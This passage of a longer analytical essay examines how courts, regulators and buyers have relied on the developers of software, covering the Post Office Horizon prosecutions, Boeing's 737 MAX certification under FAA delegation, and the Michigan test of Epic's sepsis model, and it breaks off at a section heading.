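The courts deferred to Fujitsu, the software's developer. At the Guildford trial, a Fujitsu engineer testified on whether the software worked, and the defence's expert had not seen the Known Error Log. The presumption was not decisive in that trial, because the prosecution called a witness on reliability. It probably mattered more in cases that never reached a jury, where defendants pleaded guilty because they had no way to rebut the computer evidence.

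The Post Office's conduct is harder to classify. An investigator who had heard only Fujitsu's assurances and believed them trusted Fujitsu too much, while an employee who vouched for Horizon knowing that it could show false losses was concealing the truth. The Inquiry's phrase about people who knew or should have known covers both. By October 2010 the Post Office had a written report of a specific fault, and after July 2013 its lawyers had advice that its main technical witness was unsafe to use, so trust in Fujitsu cannot explain its silence after that.

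If Misra's judge had required independent evidence of Horizon's reliability, Fujitsu's engineer could not have supplied it, and the lack of it would have been obvious even to people who believed everything the engineer said. But no rule about software would by itself have made the Post Office hand over the Clarke Advice. Its duties as a prosecutor already required it to act on the advice, but enforcing those duties required someone outside the Post Office to know that there was something to hand over.

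Penalties have also been slow. Fujitsu accepted in 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. According to a headline in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, the contribution is expected "very soon".

### Seventeen phantom shortfalls a year

A court could have been suspicious of Horizon's shortfalls even without knowing about any particular bug. Suppose 14,000 branches each produce accounts once a month, and a software fault creates a phantom shortfall in 1 set of accounts in 10,000. The branches would produce 168,000 sets of accounts a year, about 17 of which would contain a phantom shortfall.

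A prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury that this system is right 99.99% of the time, and the jurors might infer that the defendant has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent. Statisticians call this inference the prosecutor's fallacy. Investigators picked out the defendant's branch because the system reported a shortfall there, so the jury needs to know what share of reported shortfalls are false. That share depends on how common theft is, by the same Bayesian reasoning that applies to a vendor's assurance.

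| Thefts a year that cause a similar shortfall | Chance that a given shortfall is a phantom |
|---|---|
| 17 | 50% |
| 50 | 25% |
| 150 | 10% |
| 500 | 3% |

Even with 150 thefts a year, one in ten of these shortfalls would be the result of a software fault, so a jury with no other evidence could not be sure that the defendant was a thief. Mistakes in counting cash weaken the inference from shortfall to theft further, because they produce real discrepancies without any theft. Other evidence can strengthen it. If a subpostmaster with a £50,000 shortfall has paid off a £50,000 debt in cash, a software fault becomes a much less likely explanation. The prosecution had no such evidence in Misra's case.

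Software faults don't occur at random, so the same fault can cause a run of shortfalls at one branch. An unreliable connection, or a clerk who habitually presses keys in an unusual order, may trigger it every month. A run looks more damning than a single shortfall because, if phantom shortfalls occurred at random, two would hit the same branch in the same year only about once a century across the whole network. Treating the second shortfall as fresh evidence of theft is the same mistake as that of the engineers who assumed that different versions of a program would fail independently.

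The 1 in 10,000 rate is invented, and nobody has established the true one. But 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 come to about 55 a year, so even an error rate this low could have accounted for nearly a third of them if every phantom shortfall had led to a conviction. The Post Office could therefore have had many innocent people convicted using a system that was usually right.

### Three ways to change the rule

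Marshall, Christie and colleagues, a group of lawyers and engineers that included Littlewood, proposed a two-stage procedure in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). The party relying on the software would first disclose the software's known errors and records of how the organisation had managed changes, faults and security. If those records were missing or revealed a relevant problem, that party would then have to prove that the output was reliable. This would help defendants, who cannot name a fault without seeing the records, and it requires little extra work, because a competently run system should have such records already. However, a developer that avoids looking for faults will have a short error log, so a court would need to treat poor record-keeping as a reason for doubt.

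Another option is to put the burden of proof back on the party relying on the software. In its evidence to the government, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that prosecutors and developers should have to establish a system's reliability, and that prosecutors should treat the error rates of probabilistic systems as evidence that may help the accused. The briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), from the law reform charity JUSTICE, also supported admissibility requirements for computer evidence.

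In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed the simplest version, an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have reinstated section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The Horizon cases give reason to doubt that this would be enough. Fujitsu's employees kept using the language of section 69 in their witness statements long after its repeal, saying that the system had been operating properly at all material times or that any fault had not affected its records. Mr Justice Fraser found that this was standard company wording. If a court accepted such a statement as proof, it would only be replacing the presumption with a developer's assurance.

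A code of practice could specify what counts as proof, including which records an organisation must keep, which tests it must run and who is independent enough to run them. England already has a statutory code for forensic science, and courts can take a failure to follow it into account. In Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on their output, according to a letter from the justice minister. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, summarised the letter in the Lords in March 2026. A code would spare each judge from inventing a standard, but it could become a box-ticking exercise, and whoever drafted it would probably need help from developers.

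The main objection to all such proposals is that they would slow the courts down. Computer evidence is now common in prosecutions for fraud, rape and driving offences. The Ministry of Justice warns that a revived section 69 might apply to everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages. The New Law Journal points out that any change could greatly affect how quickly courts complete cases. If prosecutors had to call a software expert in every speeding case, defendants with no real dispute about the evidence could use the requirement to cause delay, and victims of serious crimes would wait longer for trials.

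This is a strong argument against requiring proof in every case, but a weaker one against requiring it when the software is seriously disputed. Chakrabarti's revised amendment in March would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Courts would have admitted most text messages and speeding records as before. According to Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot also told the Lords that France, Germany and India were stricter than England about computer evidence and that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. The comparison is encouraging but loose, since those countries' procedures differ from England's in many other ways.

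Even under the revised amendment, a judge in 2010 might well have decided that nobody could reasonably challenge a system that thousands of branches used every day. The accused would still have needed the error log to show otherwise. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who supported the amendment, asked in the same debate how people could contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it, according to Parallel Parliament. Early disclosure would help defendants more than a right to challenge evidence they cannot examine.

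The ministry has suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's output. This would exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, which the ministry says includes photographs, text messages, breathalyser readings and reports of what police extract from mobile phones. The limit would keep the workload down, but the distinction is doubtful because a breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from a sensor's signal, and a phone extraction program can omit a message or give it the wrong time. A better test might be whether a software error could plausibly change what the evidence shows about the fact in dispute.

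### What the government has decided

The ministry's call for evidence ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025. The presumption was still law on 10 March 2026, when Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that the government seemed to have filed the issue under "too hard to deal with".

By then Arbuthnot had met the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, and told the House that she seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases and can change without a new Act of Parliament. According to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, saying that much would depend on the detail of the rules and of guidance for prosecutors. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has spoken of work to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial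 legal presumption on computer evidence*.

New rules could require early disclosure of known errors, which might be the most useful change. But Arbuthnot observed that this approach would leave the presumption in place, and asked for matching changes to the rules for civil cases like Castleton's. As of March 2026, there was a plan to make the presumption easier to challenge but no decision to abolish it.

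The Inquiry's account is also incomplete. Its first volume, published in July 2025, dealt mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and with compensation, and left a detailed account of the Post Office's and Fujitsu's conduct to later volumes. The final volume had apparently not appeared by 13 October 2026, since the Cabinet Office's page tracking the Inquiry's recommendations, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), lists no new volume among its updates up to that date.

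The same argument has begun again over Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. It did not run on a network, and staff installed it from floppy disks. According to Parallel Parliament, Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had initially said it had no information about Capture, but was now opposing the first Capture appeal to reach the Court of Appeal. The woman whose conviction was being appealed had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

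Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, began by assuming that the current version of Horizon, which dates from 2017, was far more robust than its predecessors. After hearing from Fujitsu and from subpostmasters who use it, he wrote in the 2025 volume of the Inquiry's report that this assumption might no longer be wholly justified.

### Trade secrets and Rule 707 in American courts

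American defendants have faced a different obstacle, because developers have claimed that their code is a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in New Jersey relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Its developer, Cybergenetics, offered to let the defence inspect the source code only under strict conditions, including liability of $1 million if the code leaked. The company argued that its validation studies already showed the program worked, and that reading the 170,000 lines of code would take about eight and a half years.

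Cybergenetics had a point about testing, because running a program on DNA mixtures whose contributors are known measures its errors directly, while someone reading the code may miss them. But the company's staff had run or co-written many of the studies, so those studies were not independent evidence. Tests can also miss a fault that affects only unusual samples. The New Jersey appeals court noted problems in similar programs, including a coding error in STRmix that affected 60 cases in Australia.

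The court ordered Cybergenetics to give the defence's experts access to the code under a protective order, before the trial judge decided whether to admit the results. Such an order lets experts look for faults but forbids them to share the code with competitors, which addresses most of the commercial objection. Other courts have been more deferential. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court allowed Cybergenetics to withhold the same program's code from a murder defendant.

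Federal rules already require expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable. That requirement does not cover a machine's conclusion presented by someone who is not an expert, such as a police officer who ran a facial recognition search without knowing how the program works. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to such output. The rules committee held two hearings on the proposal and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some commenters thought the rule was premature, and most objected that its term "machine-generated" was too broad.

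On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward and revised it for further study. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new draft, which covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the other side and independent evaluators can access it, for example through research licences.

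No version of the rule is in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years. Officials are moving towards shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed treating an AI system's statements as hearsay instead, which would bring them under the existing restrictions on repeating in court what somebody else said. Some of these statements would still be admissible, as Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) explains.

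Even if the revised Rule 707 took effect, it might not help a defendant in Misra's position. The rule defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Horizon recorded transactions and added them up, so a prosecutor could argue that it was ordinary accounting software, which the rule would not cover.

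## Regulators that delegate certification to the manufacturer

English criminal courts could accept Horizon's output because the law did not require anyone to check the software first. In the United States, by contrast, no airline may carry passengers in a new model of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that the design meets federal safety rules. But the FAA lets manufacturers' employees make many of those findings, an arrangement called *delegated certification*. Boeing employees made many of the findings for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

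### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate, and each finished plane by issuing an airworthiness certificate. To get a type certificate, a manufacturer must show that its design complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. This usually takes five to eight years, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The Secretary of Transportation set up that committee, the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, after the crashes.

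Boeing asked the FAA to approve the MAX by amending the original 737's 1967 type certificate instead of issuing a new one. When the FAA reviews an amended design, it looks at the parts that have changed and the parts those changes affect, so the review depends heavily on what the manufacturer reports as a change.

Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a company run a unit whose members act on the FAA's behalf. They examine test results and safety analyses, and can find that part of a design complies with FAA regulations. Boeing employs the members of its unit, known as authorised representatives, and Boeing managers supervise their daily work. An FAA office oversees the unit as a whole and makes the findings that the FAA has not delegated.

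A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined this arrangement in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they covered five Boeing airliner programmes. The representatives also could not freely discuss their doubts with these engineers. Under Boeing's procedures, they were supposed to try to settle a problem inside the unit first. A representative could call an FAA engineer to understand one of the FAA's documented methods, but then had to summarise the conversation for the unit.

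The FAA issues the type certificate itself and decides which work to delegate. It initially delegated 35 of the MAX project's 93 certification plans. According to the special committee, it delegated more as its confidence in the design and in Boeing grew. The work it first kept and later delegated included safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software involved in both crashes.

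### How Boeing described MCAS

MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which affected how the plane handled. The first version was for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make.

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. They feared that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact", according to their minutes in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). An authorised representative agreed with the plan.

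Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before switching from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and an option on 191 more.

The FAA accepted Boeing's judgment of what was significant. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) describes an audit in which the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that FAA staff did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not classed it as significant. The FAA could have asked for a list of everything on the plane that moved a flight control without a pilot's command. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the rules had never anticipated. Its members thought that FAA engineers who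 fully understood this would probably have ordered a special analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Flight tests showed that the MAX also handled badly at low speed, close to a stall. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds. The redesign let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from 0.6. Since MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, an unwanted activation could now last more than nine seconds instead of about two.

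Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. One of the managers, the MAX's chief project engineer, later told committee staff that he hadn't known MCAS depended on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on his engineers' advice, so deference occurred inside Boeing as well.

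Boeing did not submit certification documents on the increase in MCAS's power, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The FAA's certification engineers did not learn of the changes, according to Courthouse News, and neither did the FAA engineers who approved pilot training requirements, according to Insurance Journal (2020). FAA pilots who test-flew the MAX did know about the changes.

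The FAA relied on certification plans that Boeing had not updated. It could have required Boeing to resubmit its safety documents after each design change, and it could have asked its own test pilots about the aircraft they had been flying.

### The hazard rating and the four-second pilot

Boeing had to rate the danger of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. That rating determines how rare the failure must be and whether the design may depend on a single part.

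| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate | May a single fault cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Extra work for the crew, discomfort or minor injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | Yes |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million flight hours | Yes |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the plane | 1 in a billion flight hours | No |

Boeing rated an unwanted activation as major in ordinary flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. To meet the limit for a hazardous failure, it multiplied the chance of a fault by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the plane would be in such a manoeuvre. A system that failed once in 10,000 hours could therefore pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing test flights, and that using it this way was not standard practice.

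The FAA received a summary of the ratings too late to influence the design, and without the detailed assumptions behind them. It could have asked for the full analysis at the start and again after the redesign. Boeing had no new analysis to send after the redesign because it had not repeated its study of what would happen if parts of MCAS failed.

The most important assumption was that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to notice the problem and three to act. By then, the stabiliser would have moved only a little over one degree. The response times came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The panel found no studies that supported them. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

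In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the outcome "catastrophic". The House committee found this result in at least six internal Boeing documents. At least four authorised representatives knew of it, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had sent it to the FAA.

The FAA relied on its own old guidance and on Boeing's application of it. A few days of simulator sessions with airline crews who had not been told what to expect would have tested the assumption about how pilots would react.

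### One sensor

Because Boeing had not rated the failure as catastrophic, it could let MCAS depend on one sensor. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the plane meets the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight. An authorised representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to such a failure, but Boeing kept the design.

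The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the documents Boeing gave the FAA would not have made FAA engineers aware of which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA could have learned both from a one-page diagram. Instead it relied on Boeing's hazard rating, which assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The hazard rating, the failure calculation and the approved design all depended on that untested assumption, though an FAA engineer might have taken them as three separate reasons for confidence.

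The day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out that the crew should cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this in his log entry. The next crew fought more than 20 activations before crashing into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. In March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

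Both airlines faced allegations of poor maintenance, and the missing log entry left the second Lion Air crew without useful information. But the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the stabiliser movement among the safety issues it had to resolve. All three were features of Boeing's design.

### What Boeing withheld and what the FAA failed to use

The FAA responded to criticism by pointing out that certification depends on "complete, candid information from manufacturers", Insurance Journal reported. Boeing did withhold information, most clearly the simulator result, though no rule required it to share that result.

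Another is a cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most MAXs. An authorised representative agreed to a plan to postpone the repair until 2020. Without telling the FAA or the airlines, Boeing kept delivering planes with the fault, about 200 of them by the time of the Lion Air crash. The alert was part of the design the FAA had approved, so these planes did not match their type certificate.

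The inspector general found that Boeing's briefings to some FAA staff mentioned the extension of MCAS to low speeds but played down its importance. Separate groups at the FAA each received part of the information about MCAS, and nobody put the parts together. Boeing was to blame for the incomplete documents, but the FAA was responsible for making sure that its test pilots and engineers talked to each other.

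After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew that MCAS was dangerous. In a December 2018 risk analysis, it estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA had already told crews which emergency procedure to follow, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, again relying on pilots to react in time.

In January 2019, FAA staff met with Boeing and asked detailed questions about MCAS. According to Gates, their subsequent report concluded that an independent reviewer of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked. FAA managers were still reviewing the report when the second plane crashed. FAA staff had found the weakness in Boeing's assessment within weeks of asking, but the agency had had about five years to ask.

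The DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff, was much harsher and accused the FAA of regulatory capture. But it also noted that Boeing and the FAA both said the MAX complied with the rules, and argued that two crashes of a compliant plane showed that the rules were inadequate. If so, stricter enforcement of the same rules would not have been enough.

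### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The survey doesn't show how many findings were wrong. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, and a representative can feel pressure and still refuse to sign. However, the committee documented four matters on which representatives failed to pass important information to the FAA: the plan to play down MCAS, the simulator result, the broken alert, and a set of concerns from June 2016.

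After a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA asked about repeated activations and false sensor readings, which would later play a critical part in both 737 MAX crashes. Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. Delegation had worked to the extent that it put someone who knew the plane well enough to see the danger in a position to act for the regulator. But that person worked for Boeing and had to raise the problem there first.

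Moving the work into the FAA would not necessarily have made it independent either. The committee described cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA safety staff, 43% thought the agency delegated too much, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns.

### The defence of delegation

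Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* quotes the special committee as calling delegation "an appropriate and effective tool". The committee warned that radical changes could undermine the collaboration and expertise on which aviation safety depends. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not oppose delegation either, observing that most aviation authorities delegate. It thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. Replacing 1,500 Boeing specialists with FAA staff would be slow and expensive, and the FAA would probably have to recruit many of the replacements from Boeing.

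The special committee also cited aviation's safety record. Deaths per 100 million passengers on American airlines fell from 80.9 in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. The improvement is real, but these figures exaggerate it because 1996 was an exceptionally bad year, with three crashes that killed about 500 people. The figures also leave out both MAX crashes, which fell within the 2019 fiscal year, because the airlines were foreign. A measure of how well the FAA certifies planes would have to include those deaths.

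Flying became much safer while the FAA was delegating certification work, so delegation is compatible with a very good safety record. But training, technology and operating procedures also improved over that period, so overall accident figures don't isolate the effect of delegation.

The committee asked a wide range of experts whether a new type certificate would have made the MAX safer, and they consistently said no. It interviewed FAA officials, Boeing engineers and outsiders, and called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory". That approach may have encouraged people to speak freely, but it tested their claims poorly. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who later sponsored the reform law, complained that the report "falls short", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020).

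Downer's argument that regulators lack the builders' know-how is the best defence of delegation, but it does not fit MCAS well. An FAA engineer did not need years at Boeing to ask how many sensors the software used, how far it could move the stabiliser, and how long a surprised pilot took to respond. Delegation makes sense for the thousands of routine findings in which representatives compare familiar parts with settled rules, but it is much harder to justify for a new function that can override the pilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It made this judgement in hindsight, but the simplicity of the missing facts supports it.

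### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but restricted it. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. Before the FAA delegates findings of compliance for critical design features, it must check the assumptions about human behaviour, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds.

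The law also gives the FAA a say in who becomes an authorised representative, and requires it to assign advisers whom representatives can consult directly. It lets the FAA impose larger penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on representatives. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing settled two cases involving allegations of such pressure for $1.21 million in February 2021, two months after the law passed. The settlement was slightly more than the discount Boeing would have owed Southwest on one plane.

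The FAA had exempted the MAX from a requirement for a modern crew-alerting system after accepting Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and too expensive. The law barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without such a system after December 2022. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification as the deadline approached, and Congress lifted it for them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

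The law required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. In 2024 the FAA panel reported that Boeing employees, including ODA members, doubted they could report safety problems without retaliation. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA still had trouble handling allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's manufacturing.

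Two of the 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 audit are also still listed as open. One is to update the rule on amended type certificates to deal with new technology in old designs. MCAS needed so little review because it was added to an old design under that rule.

### What the FAA took from Boeing and gave back

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. The FAA also ran new simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, but Boeing improperly influenced them, according to a staff investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee. If that is right, the tests meant to replace Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions were not fully independent of Boeing.

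In 2019 the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished MAXs, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. These certificates confirm that a particular plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Withdrawing Boeing's authority to issue them would not have caught MCAS, which was part of the approved design. Boeing kept its wider ODA, under which its employees make findings about designs, and the FAA renewed it for three years in 2025.

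In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA limited production to 38 MAXs a month. It has since raised the limit in stages to 47.

From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying all its MAXs and 787s, saying that the company's findings had been similar to those of government inspectors (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). FAA inspectors still work in Boeing's factories, and the agency says they can now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

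The trial gave the FAA a better basis for delegation than its growing confidence during the MAX project had, because the FAA could compare its own inspectors' findings with Boeing's. But the two sides inspected different planes, and Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching the results. Occasional unannounced reinspections of planes Boeing has passed would show whether Boeing is maintaining its standards now that the trial is over.

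### How the fraud case ended

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing technical pilots deceived the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements when they concealed that MCAS could now operate at low speed. Boeing admitted the facts under an agreement that let it avoid trial if it kept certain promises for three years. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of that was compensation for airlines and victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

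By the honesty condition given earlier, a $243.6 million penalty would deter a lie worth $200 million (the discount on Southwest's firm orders) only if the chance of detection were at least 45%. Boeing lost far more from the grounding, roughly $20 billion in total. Safety was therefore in the company's interest, but that did not help when the people making decisions believed that pilots would cope.

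Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS.

In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising an independent monitor. Under a new agreement in 2025, the department dropped the prosecution, and Boeing promised to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including more money for the families and for its own safety and compliance programmes. Boeing also agreed to hire a compliance consultant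 instead of an independent monitor.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that he disagreed with the government's view that dismissal was in the public interest, but that he had no authority to refuse it on that ground. Some of the victims' families appealed.

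## Buyers who rely on vendors' accuracy claims

An airline buying a new airliner can rely on the FAA's approval of the design, even if the manufacturer's employees did much of the work behind it. Many buyers of AI products have no such approval to rely on. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, the developer, Epic Systems, did not need a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first, and no formal system existed for monitoring the program across hospitals. Hospitals could test the program themselves or rely on Epic's claims about its accuracy.

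### From the test set to the contract

A vendor's engineers test a program on past cases for which they think they know the right answers, and count how often it agrees. The vendor puts the result in an information sheet and a sales presentation, and the buyer copies it into its approval file, but the contract may leave it out. According to a Federal Trade Commission complaint (2023), the drugstore chain Rite Aid bought facial recognition software under a contract in which the vendor made "no representations or warranties" about accuracy. A buyer who relies on an advertised figure and signs such a contract will probably bear the loss if the figure is wrong.

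Even if a vendor counts honestly, its results can mislead a buyer whose cases come from a different population. Suppose the benefits agency's fraud detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. If the vendor tests it where one claim in ten is fraudulent, the detector will flag 90 frauds and 45 honest claims in every 1,000, so two thirds of its flags will be right. If only one claim in a hundred at the agency is fraudulent, it will flag 9 frauds and about 50 honest claims, so only 15% of its flags will be right. The error rates can also differ between populations. The sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. For this sort of reason, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box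 Fallacy* that approval should attach to a specific use of a model, not to the model in general.

The vendor also decides what counts as success. It could score a fraud flag as correct whenever the claimant did not appeal, although many innocent people never appeal. Most such programs produce a score and raise an alert only above a threshold, which the vendor usually chooses. A lower threshold catches more frauds but also flags more honest people. A vendor could truthfully quote the detection rate at a low threshold and the false alarm rate at a high one, even though no single threshold gives both results.

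The test cases may be too closely related to the cases used to train the program. If one person's claims appear in both sets, the program may do well by recognising the person. An input can also reveal the answer, such as a field that is filled in only after an investigator opens a case.

### The Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The program had scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers compared those scores with whether the patient developed sepsis, which they defined using public health surveillance criteria and diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs. By that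 definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (MedCity News, 2021) wrongly described it as the share of patients the program classifies correctly. A hospital administrator could just as easily read Epic's 0.83 as "83% accurate".

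The researchers also counted alerts at a threshold score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. Their totals convert to these rates:

| Outcome | Per 1,000 hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Sepsis, and the program alerted | 22 |
| Sepsis, and the program did not alert | 44 |
| No sepsis, but the program alerted | 159 |
| No sepsis and no alert | 775 |

The program therefore caught a third of the sepsis cases, and about one alert in eight was right. If staff had reassessed patients at every alert, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model*.

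Even the 22 correct alerts overstate the program's benefit, because doctors had already noticed most of those patients. Only about 5 of the 22 had not received timely antibiotics. Of the 44 patients the program missed, about 27 received timely antibiotics anyway. That leaves about 18 patients in every 1,000 stays whom neither the program nor the doctors caught in time.

### Why the figures differed

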